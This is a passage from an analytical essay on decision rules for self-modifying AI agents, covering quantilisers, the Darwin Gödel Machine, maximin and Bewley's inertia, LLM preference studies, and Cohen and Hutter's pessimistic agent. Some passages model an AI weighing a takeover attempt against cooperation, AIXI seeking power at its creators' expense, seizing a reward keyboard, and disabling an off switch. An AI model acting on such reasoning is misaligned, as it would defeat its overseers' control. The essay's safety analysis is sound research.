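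where V is the variance of the prior and E is the variance of the error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls harder on estimates that are less reliable.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The agent estimates that a minor change to its program is worth 5, with an error variance of 1, and that a complete rewrite is worth 8, with an error variance of 9.

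| Option | Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Complete rewrite | 8 | 9 | 4/13 | About 2.5 |

If the agent took the estimates at face value, it would choose the complete rewrite, but after adjusting them it prefers the minor change. If it could also keep its present program and knew that this was worth 3, the complete rewrite would rank last. The agent still uses precise probabilities and maximises expected utility. It is cautious because it assigns precise probabilities to its own errors as well as to the world. An agent will usually know less about the results of unfamiliar actions, so this caution counts most against extreme ones.

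Smith and Winkler proved that the optimiser's curse disappears if the agent chooses by these adjusted values. This result depends on the prior being right. In the example, the complete rewrite is again the better option if the prior variance is above about 12.3. With a variance of 40, the rewrite is worth about 6.5 and the minor change about 4.9. A high prior mean could also make the agent more adventurous, since shrinkage would then raise a low estimate.

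Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get these distributions. The agent could learn them from the options themselves, since the spread of many estimates is evidence of how much the true values vary. Hierarchical models can do this. According to a statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper relies on such models, as does a similar paper that the statistician co-wrote at about the same time. The method helps less when an agent is considering the first rewrite of its kind.

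Ben-Haim's own suggestion doesn't need a prior. The agent sets a target value, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most, relative to its usual error, without the true value falling below the target. If the target is 3, the agent should make the minor change, because its estimate could be too high by (5 − 3)/1 = 2 standard deviations, compared with (8 − 3)/3, or about 1.7, for the complete rewrite. If the target is 4, the figures are 1 and about 1.3, so the agent should choose the complete rewrite. The choice therefore depends on the target, and a demanding target favours the option with the higher but less certain estimate.

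### Satisficers and quantilisers

An agent that aims for a target is a satisficer in Simon's sense. A satisficer may take extreme actions, because building a maximiser to do the work can be an excellent way to reach a target, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer a modest plan. Some AI safety researchers had hoped that satisficers would have less reason than maximisers to take such actions, because they don't need the best possible result.

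In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different kind of limited agent, the quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often a person would take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, its behaviour approaches a maximiser's.

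MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the main guarantee for quantilisers. If actions can do harm that the utility function leaves out, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of acting by the base distribution. This is because the quantiliser spreads its choice over a share q of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution.

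Suppose a person would pick one of 1,000 actions at random, and one of them causes 1,000 units of hidden harm. The person's expected harm is 1 unit. If the harmful action has the highest expected utility, a maximiser is certain to take it and cause all 1,000 units. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 actions, so its expected harm is 10 units, and with q at 0.01 it is 100. The same reasoning applies to self-modification. If a person in the agent's position would install a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 will do so at most once in 100,000. The quantiliser can have exact credences throughout, and it avoids extreme actions because it doesn't always take the one with the highest expected utility.

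The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour already carries a substantial risk of disaster, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a quantiliser that makes ten separate choices with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the policy, but it assumes a certain independence among the costs.

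Whether a designer should use a quantiliser depends on what the utility function might have left out. *When to use quantilization* compares three cases, assuming that people's ordinary behaviour does limited hidden harm on average.

- Hidden effects can only be harmful, and the harm has no limit. A quantiliser then offers the best guarantee, although plain imitation may be the best form of it.
- Hidden harm has a limit, but hidden benefits have none. Depending on the figures, it is better to maximise or to imitate.
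- Hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited. Only imitation is safe.

In the last case, people's behaviour may be acceptable on average only because some of their actions do a great deal of unnoticed good. A quantiliser that replaced those actions with ones of higher measured utility could still do all the harm without the good that made up for it. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the natural model of a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether any important task fits the case that suits quantilisers.

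### Replacing proof with testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Researchers who build self-modifying programs have mostly given up this requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on its language model's training. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

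The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes one improvement.
3. It edits its own code to make the change, which produces a new agent.
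4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse if the agent making the edits never improved, or if each new version had to build on the latest one. The language model and the rules for keeping and selecting agents stayed the same throughout, so the agents rewrote only part of what determined their behaviour.

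The optimiser's curse also affects testing. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes the same inflation in the score of the best of many models tested on one shared set of examples. If 80 versions of an agent would each solve half of all possible tasks, and researchers give each version its own test of 100 tasks, the top scorer will solve about 62. An effect of that size could lead researchers to keep the wrong version, but it can't easily explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also report that the improvements carried over to other language models and tasks, which luck on one test wouldn't produce.

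A more basic assumption is that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that editing one's own code is a programming task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descendants. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's requirement that a rewrite be judged together with the rewrites it makes possible. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two more systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

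Tětek and colleagues' theorem doesn't describe these programs, since they don't plan over an infinite future with a fixed utility function. Unlike the theorem's agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps an archive of old versions, including some that scored poorly, so one bad rewrite doesn't commit it to a bad line of successors. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments under human supervision, and rewriting is a less extreme action if someone can undo it.

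### Rewrites that destroy the ability to learn

A rewrite can improve an agent's performance now but leave it unable to learn later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, worked out when this can happen. They study an agent that learns to classify examples and changes itself only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, it doesn't have to consider what the change will lead to later.

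Their standard for successful learning is common in machine learning theory. An agent can represent a family of rules, and it can learn if enough examples, whatever their source, will with high probability lead it to a rule almost as good as the best in the family. This is possible only if the family has limited capacity. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

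In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it can rewrite itself to use polynomials of a higher degree. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points. Suppose the agent has 20 examples whose labels come from coin tosses. Each increase in degree may help it fit more of them, and at degree 19 it can fit all 20, but it will still classify only about half of new examples correctly. If the agent's utility depends on how well it fits the examples it has, each increase in degree may look like an improvement.

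Wang and colleagues proved that self-modification preserves an agent's ability to learn if and only if the combined set of rules it could reach by rewriting itself has limited capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because many small sets of rules can combine into a very large one. Changing how the agent searches for a rule does no harm as long as the agent can represent only the same rules as before.

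Under one proposed test, the agent may accept a change only if the change reduces errors on separate validation data by at least a fixed margin and keeps the agent's capacity below a cap that depends on the number of training examples. The margin guards against changes that look better by luck, and the cap keeps capacity from growing too large for the amount of training data.

These results assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source. An agent that acts in the world changes what it will observe next, so its examples don't meet this assumption. Learning can still work in practice without the guarantee. For example, large neural networks learn well from real data even though they can often fit random labels.

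The same danger affects people's ability to correct an agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on Wang and colleagues' work to argue that an agent whose capacity grows without limit may stop generalising from the finite number of corrections people can give it. It could then behave properly in every case they had corrected but repeat the mistake everywhere else.

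## Choice rules for agents with sets of probabilities

However well an agent reasons, it needs a further rule when the distributions in its credal set disagree about which action is best.

Economists and philosophers have proposed several choice rules for agents with sets of probabilities. These rules differ on the earlier choice between keeping a program, which is worth 60 for certain, and rewriting it, which has an expected value of 50 to 80 because the agent's credence p in success ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

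### Judging by the worst case

Maximin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set. The rewrite's lowest expected utility is 50, so a maximin agent keeps its program. The agent assumes the worst distribution in the set for each option, not the worst outcome, so it would still accept a rewrite that it was 99 per cent sure would work.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between pessimism and optimism. Applied to a credal set, his rule is

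value = w × lowest expected utility + (1 − w) × highest expected utility

where w is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's pessimism. With w at 1 the rule is maximin. The rewrite is worth 80 − 30w, so a Hurwicz agent rewrites its program if w is below 2/3 and keeps it if w is above 2/3.

An agent can dislike ambiguity in small bets without being cautious about self-modification. With Ellsberg's urn, any w above 1/2 produces the usual preference for known odds. An agent with w at 0.6 therefore bets as Ellsberg's subjects did, but it values the rewrite at 62 and goes ahead.

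Both rules satisfy completeness and transitivity because they give each option a single number, but they violate the sure-thing principle. To see how, suppose an agent must install one of three programs before it knows what work it will get. The work will be either mostly arithmetic or mostly language, and the agent's credence p that it will be mostly arithmetic ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Program | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
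|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic specialist | 100p | 30 | 70 |
| Language specialist | 100(1 − p) | 30 | 70 |
| Generalist | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A maximin agent prefers the generalist to the arithmetic specialist, because the generalist's worst-case expected value is 45 and the specialist's is 30. Suppose that after the agent chooses, someone will toss a fair coin and replace its choice with the language specialist if the coin lands heads. Choosing the generalist is then worth 37.5 in the worst case, when p is 0.7. Choosing the arithmetic specialist is worth 50 whatever p is, because each specialist does well exactly when the other does badly. The agent now prefers the arithmetic specialist, even though the coin toss gives both options the same chance of being replaced by the language specialist.

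Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which axioms lead to maximin. They used a variant of Savage's framework in which the agent can mix acts at known odds, for example by tossing the coin. Their axioms require the agent's preference between two options to stay the same when a common element is added to both, but only if that element is worth the same in every state of the world, as the generalist is and the language specialist isn't. The agent must also be averse to uncertainty: if it is indifferent between two options, it must like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. An agent that obeys these axioms, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a requirement to respect improvements in every state, chooses as though it applied maximin to a credal set.

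A Hurwicz agent can break the second requirement. When w is 0.25, it values each specialist at 60 and the toss between them at 50, so it prefers committing to one specialist over the toss.

### Rules that can leave the choice open

Maximality permits an option unless some other option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Both rules permit the agent either to keep its program, which is better if p is below 0.6, or to rewrite it, which is better if p is above 0.6.

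Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they disagree about the three programs. Maximality permits the generalist because neither specialist beats it under every distribution. Each specialist is worth only 30 at one end of the range. But whatever p is, one of the specialists is worth at least 50, so no distribution in the set makes the generalist the best choice, and E-admissibility forbids it.

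Maximin requires the generalist, which E-admissibility forbids. A defender of E-admissibility can say that the generalist isn't best under any distribution in the agent's set. An opponent can reply that no specialist is best under all of them, and that whichever one the agent picks may be worth as little as 30. I find neither argument decisive, but the dispute disappears if the agent can toss a coin between the specialists. The toss is worth 50 under every distribution, so maximality then forbids the generalist too, and maximin prefers the toss. Peter Walley, a statistician, showed that under mild conditions E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever the agent can randomise freely.

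Maximality gives up completeness but keeps the counterpart of the sure-thing principle, because adding the same element to two options never changes which distributions favour which option. E-admissibility also gives up the assumption that preferences between pairs determine choices from larger sets. It permits either option in a choice between the generalist and one specialist, but forbids the generalist when both specialists are available. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, accordingly places Levi's theory outside the family of standards that rank options by a single value, which includes maximin. He also notes that Levi could explain the choices Allais described without giving up independence, the axiom they seem to violate, by letting utilities as well as probabilities be indeterminate.

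Levi added a second step, which allows the agent to choose the E-admissible option with the best worst case. With this step, the agent in the rewrite example keeps its program. In the choice among three programs, the agent still can't choose the generalist, because the first step excludes it.

### Staying put unless every distribution favours a change

Bewley uses the same comparison as maximality, but adds an assumption he calls inertia. The agent leaves its status quo only for an option with higher expected utility under every distribution in its credal set. If several options pass this test, it may take any of them that no other option beats under every distribution.

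If the status quo is the present program, the agent keeps it, because the rewrite is worse when p is 0.5. If tests then narrowed its credences to between 0.65 and 0.8, the rewrite would be worth at least 65 under every distribution, and the agent would choose the rewrite under this rule and every other rule here.

Bewley argues that dropping completeness is rational because a rational person does the best they can for their own interests and values, and when those don't settle a choice, no option violates them. He treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and thinks it would be equally rational to pick an option that the agent can't compare with its starting point. Inertia appeals to him because it explains behaviour. Someone who finds a new investment hard to evaluate will usually leave it alone, since it would have to look profitable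 under every distribution in a large set.

### When carrying on is the uncertain option

So far, the agent's present program has also been the option with a known value. Suppose instead that conditions have changed and nobody knows how well the present program will perform, so keeping it has an expected utility from 40 to 90. The agent could erase itself and install a thoroughly tested replacement worth 55 in any conditions. In the table, the precise agent has the credence at the midpoint of each range, and the status quo is the present program.

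| Rule | Savage axiom it gives up | Rewrite worth 50 to 80, keeping worth 60 | Rewrite worth 65 to 80, keeping worth 60 | Carrying on worth 40 to 90, replacement worth 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise expected utility | None | Rewrites | Rewrites | Carries on |
| Maximin | Sure-thing principle | Keeps | Rewrites | Replaces itself |
| Hurwicz | Sure-thing principle | Rewrites if w is below 2/3 | Rewrites | Carries on if w is below 0.7 |
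| Maximality | Completeness | Either | Rewrites | Either |
| E-admissibility | Completeness, and choice by pairwise preference | Either | Rewrites | Either |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | Completeness | Keeps | Rewrites | Carries on |

The maximin agent now takes the drastic step, while the precise agent, which values carrying on at 65, does not. Ambiguity aversion favours options with known odds, which may be drastic or risky. A maximin agent would be just as willing to erase itself for a gamble with exactly a 55 per cent chance of 100 and a 45 per cent chance of nothing.

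The same reversal could affect an AI system that has to choose between cooperating for payment and attempting a takeover. Suppose that it values the payment at 80 and that its credences in being paid range from 0.5 to 0.9, so that cooperation has an expected value between 40 and 72. Suppose also that a takeover attempt has exactly a 50 per cent chance of success, and that the system values success at 100 and failure at 0, so that the attempt has an expected value of 50. An agent with a precise credence of 0.7 in being paid, the midpoint of the range, would cooperate, because it would value cooperation at 56. A maximin agent would attempt the takeover, because the lowest expected value of cooperation is 40. In practice, the system's credences about a takeover would probably be less precise than its credences about being paid, and maximin would then favour cooperation. But that depends on what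 the system knows well, so developers who wanted a maximin agent to cooperate would have to make their promises easy to verify.

Bewley noticed a related feature of maximin preferences. An agent with such preferences may behave much like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser unless it is equally well off in every state of the world. If its present position is uncertain, one distribution is worst for that position, and the agent judges small changes as though that distribution were its only credence. It has no special preference for the status quo. An inertia assumption adds one, but only once the status quo is specified.

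### What counts as the status quo for a program

Bewley gives three accounts of the status quo, all written with people in mind. Each has problems or needs supplementing when the agent is a program.

On his first account, an alternative is new if the agent had given its appearance a probability of zero, and the status quo is whatever the agent had planned before. This suits a person who receives a completely unexpected offer, but not the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, which give every possible observation a probability above zero. No observation could present such an agent with a new alternative in this sense, so inertia would never apply.

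In the second account, the agent chooses a plan for its whole life at the start. Some later choices count as new even though the agent foresees them, and the plan includes a new alternative only if every plan without it would be worse under all the distributions. Bewley proves that at least one plan meets this condition and is not itself worse, in this sense, than any other plan. He assumes there is a natural way to identify the new choices. A program's designers could supply one, for instance by treating every rewrite as new.

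In Bewley's third, looser account, an agent with limited powers keeps making approximate plans and abandons one only if it judges this necessary for an improvement. Bewley thinks this is probably the version to use in applications, and it seems the closest to how a real program would work. But the agent's choice can depend on whether its present plan or its present code counts as the status quo. Suppose it is scheduled to install the rewrite tonight unless it cancels. With the same utilities and credences, it keeps its code if the code is the status quo, but lets the rewrite go ahead if the plan is, because cancelling is worth 60 and the rewrite is worth 80 when p is 0.8.

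Designers might try to avoid the problem by defining the status quo as doing nothing. That works for a program that answers questions, but for one that is landing an aircraft, stopping is one of the most drastic things it can do. Designers could instead define the status quo as the last state that a human operator approved. This gives people control over the status quo, but makes the agent's behaviour depend on how recently anyone checked.

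Inertia also preserves changes that the agent didn't choose. If a bug installs the rewrite, the rewrite becomes the new status quo, and the agent keeps it because going back to the old program isn't better under every distribution. This is welcome if the operators made the change and want it to last, but not if nobody wanted it.

### What a permissive rule predicts

When maximality or E-admissibility permits both keeping and rewriting, we can predict only that the agent will do one or the other. Bewley concedes that this indeterminacy may be a defect, since a theory should explain as much as possible, but suspects that it is real. Critics object that the indeterminacy would be everywhere. If the agent's credences in success ranged from 0 to 1, the expected value of rewriting would range from 0 to 100, and maximality would permit rewriting any program that was less than perfect.

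When a choice rule doesn't settle what to do, a program must still do something, and what it does depends on features that the rule leaves out. Language models seem to behave this way. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), when models have too little information to settle a question about preferences, they make unstated but predictable assumptions instead of abstaining. For example, they complete a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering them an explicit "uncertain" answer prevents this in some settings but not in others.

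If the agent breaks ties at random, each repeated choice gives it another chance to abandon the status quo. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an agent with competing utility functions that must choose between acts it can't compare. The agent draws new weights for the utility functions each time, and to an observer it looks like an agent with bounded rationality. The same idea applies to credences. Suppose the agent draws p uniformly from the range 0.5 to 0.8 before each decision, then maximises. It will rewrite its program with probability 2/3. If the offer returns daily and a rewrite is irreversible, the chance that the agent still has its original program after five days is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. A permissive rule that allows an extreme action therefore gives little protection against it, unless the designers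 add a tie-break. With two options, a tie-break in favour of the present program turns maximality into Bewley's rule.

An observer who sees only choices will also find it hard to tell which rule an agent follows. Bewley points out that an observer can't tell from choices whether an agent is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Someone who has chosen x over y either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch, and either response fits some complete set of preferences. The same difficulty arises in testing whether language models have consistent preferences.

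### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour an option for its position, and fitted a utility function to the results.

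Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently across different framings, and a utility function predicted their choices better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but incompleteness is hard to detect when the model has to choose. If a model can't compare two outcomes and always picks the one that comes first, it picks each half the time across both orders, which looks like a tie. A tester could separate the cases by improving one outcome slightly, which would always break a true tie but might not change the model's choices if it can't compare the outcomes.

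Mazeika and colleagues also tested for expected utility by comparing the utility a model gave to a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap shrank as models became larger, including when the question didn't state any odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the possible candidates. A maximin agent would tend to rate such an event below the average, so this is mild evidence against strong ambiguity aversion in larger models. However, the test would miss such aversion if the candidates had similar utilities.

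Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models were asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which is consistent with Omohundro's argument about goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models resisting change.

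Later work supports that caution. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in the same way and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas urging the models to do well improved the work in 25. A utility function that fits a model's answers may therefore be little help in predicting what the model will work for.

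A model's answers can also fail to fit a single utility function when the form of the question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate the most that a described traveller would pay for each of two flights and, separately, how far one flight's price would have to change to make the traveller indifferent between them. If the estimates are $300 and $250 and both flights cost the same, the price change should be $50. The answers showed large mismatches for flights, apartments and hotels, and averaging did not remove them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, and the test assumes that a dollar always matters equally to the traveller. Even so, developers of agents that act on such estimates can't assume that the estimates come from one utility function.

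Reasoning seems to improve consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that those that reason before answering complied more often. The completeness test presented each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted both changed answers and answers like "incomparable" as failures. A model that followed maximality and openly declined to rank two options would therefore have lost marks.

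### Language models and unknown odds

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put 16 questions from psychology to four older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, asking each model each question a hundred times. One question was based on Ellsberg's two urns, where the first has an unknown mixture of red and black balls and the second has equal numbers of each. All four models gave the ambiguity-averse answer Ellsberg described every time. They differed widely on other questions about preferences, and most of them usually answered questions about probability correctly.

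Bini and colleagues class the ambiguity-averse answer as human-like and irrational, but people may be less uniform than "human-like" implies. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found in *Ever since Ellsberg* that individuals' choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known. But there was more for models other than expected utility to explain when the odds were unknown, and people varied considerably.

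Tak and colleagues offered a reasoning model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, a choice between a known 50 per cent chance of winning and an unknown one. The model strongly preferred the known chance. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, it switched sharply to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. A maximin agent with linear utility would behave this way, since maximin and expected utility agree when the credal set contains only one distribution.

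A precise agent could give the same answers, however. If its credence in each colour is 1/2, it values the two urns equally and may choose the known one every time to break the tie. Language models seem to break ties in favour of the safer option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble in at least 94 per cent of trials where it had the higher expected value. But when the gamble and a sure amount had equal expected value, most of the models tested usually took the sure amount.

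A better test would offer a larger prize for betting on the unknown urn. A precise agent with a credence of 1/2 would switch to that urn for any increase in the prize. A maximin agent with linear utility and credences from 0.4 to 0.6 would want a prize at least a quarter larger. The tester would have to repeat the offer for both colours, in case the model assigned one a higher probability. Some methods can't detect ambiguity aversion even if they use the right urns. Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices between Ellsberg-style gambles to measure how closely they followed expected utility, but his statistical model assumes a single probability function, and he says it is the wrong kind of model for detecting ambiguity aversion.

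Results from the older models may not carry over to current ones, many of which follow expected value closely when they know the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 less consistent than three other leading models. When they repeated the same question about a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, the sure amount it treated as equivalent varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against less than 0.04 for the others. Showing it the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its answer by about 1.5 tokens. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Even if a model always calculates expected value when it sees the odds, that doesn't tell us how it will choose when it isn't given probabilities.

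## Learning agents that plan for the worst case

An agent that isn't told the odds has to learn about them from what it observes. The maximin agents in the earlier examples did not learn, because each started with a fixed credal set. Some researchers have built worst-case planning into agents that do learn, and their results bear on the common objection that, because almost any action might lead to disaster, an agent that plans for the worst will either do nothing or take drastic steps to protect itself.

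### AIXI

Much of this work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, including random ones. It gives each environment a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. No computer could run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and some of them never finish. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remark that AIXI would arguably seek power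 at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a more cautious agent of the same general type. It has a large collection of world models, each giving exact probabilities for what would follow any series of actions. A mentor, such as a person, can choose an action for it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan is a discounted average of future rewards. Each step goes as follows.

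1. The agent updates the probability of every world model.
2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. It values each plan by the worst of these models and finds the plan with the highest value.
4. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
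5. If the mentor's result beats its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan is worth zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its plan.

Suppose the agent has three world models and has to choose between a familiar method and a new one.

| World model | Probability | Value of familiar method | Value of new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
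| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A precise agent values the new method at 0.79 and adopts it. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent keeps only models A and B, values the new method at 0.8 and also adopts it. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three models, values the new method at 0.1 and stays with the familiar one. The models it keeps work as a credal set, although the agent uses precise probabilities to choose them.

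The mentor keeps the agent from getting stuck when no plan looks worthwhile. Suppose one of the models the agent keeps predicts that all reward will stop at noon, whatever anyone does. At noon every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent lets the mentor act, and the next reward refutes the model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent runs out of plans with a worst-case value above zero only a finite number of times, if actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

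They also prove that in the long run the agent's own plans do at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. The agent does more than imitate the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Avoiding what has never happened

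The main safety theorem is about events that have not happened before. Let E be such an event, perhaps a catastrophe. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the true environment is one of the agent's world models;
- the models include every environment that a program can generate within certain limits on time and memory;
- a program with a somewhat tighter time limit can tell whether the history so far and the next action amount to E.

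The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior weight of what we might call the doom model. This model matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. The designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it when it happens.

The proof depends on the doom model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so no evidence before then can change their relative weights. As long as the agent keeps the doom model, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defer to the mentor. The agent can drop the doom model only if misleading evidence cuts that model's weight from w to 1 − β. The probability that the weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting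 value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound.

Rewriting its own program is an unprecedented event if the agent has never done it and its record of actions and observations would show it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not rewrite its program, however much reward a rewrite seems likely to bring. The same goes for disabling an off switch. Cohen and Hutter infer that an unprecedented event probably won't help the agent get reward, so their agent has little reason to take new and drastic steps to protect itself. If its models also predict that it will get no future reward without such steps, every plan is worth zero and the mentor decides.

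The protection weakens once the mentor has done something for the first time. For example, if the mentor has already disabled an off switch, doing it again is unprecedented only under a narrower description, such as "disabling a second switch". When the prior gives more weight to simple models, the doom model for a narrower event usually has a lower weight, so the agent needs a higher β to avoid the event.

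### What pessimism costs

The β needed can be very close to 1. If the doom model has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor control the agent for a while at the start, which should raise the weight of the true model and, with it, that of the doom model. If that brought the doom model's weight to 1 per cent, a β of 0.9999 would be enough.

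Such values make it harder for the agent to improve on its mentor. As a rough guide, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with β at 0.99 to exploit any pattern that is more than 99 per cent likely to be real, given its evidence. They guess that people often miss such patterns, so the agent could do modestly better than a human mentor. With β at 0.99999999, the only patterns the agent is sure to exploit are those that are almost certain to be real. The performance theorem holds for every β below 1, but it describes only the long run and doesn't limit how much reward the agent gives up before then.

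Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which agents' extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Those agents planned for the worst outcome, however unlikely, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst of its more credible models. Their agent would also take too much computation to run exactly unless its models were very simple.

Pessimism might also discourage tampering with rewards. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. Under one credible model, the reward is whatever number someone types, so the agent would gain by seizing the keyboard. Under another, the reward is the operator's satisfaction, and the agent would gain little by seizing it. A precise agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, but an agent that plans for the worse of the two would not. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and ask for more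 rigour before anyone relies on it.

### When the predictions run out

Cohen and Hutter added pessimism as a safety measure, but Wyeth and Hutter found that AIXI already has a form of it. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1.

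Theorists often treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest that the missing probability may as well represent total ignorance. Suppose the next observation will be A, with a utility of 100, or B, with a utility of 20. Each has a probability of 1/4, and the other 1/2 is missing. If the missing half represents ignorance, it could be split between A and B in any way, so the credal set contains every distribution that gives A a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 and gives B the rest. The lowest expected utility is 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 20 = 40.

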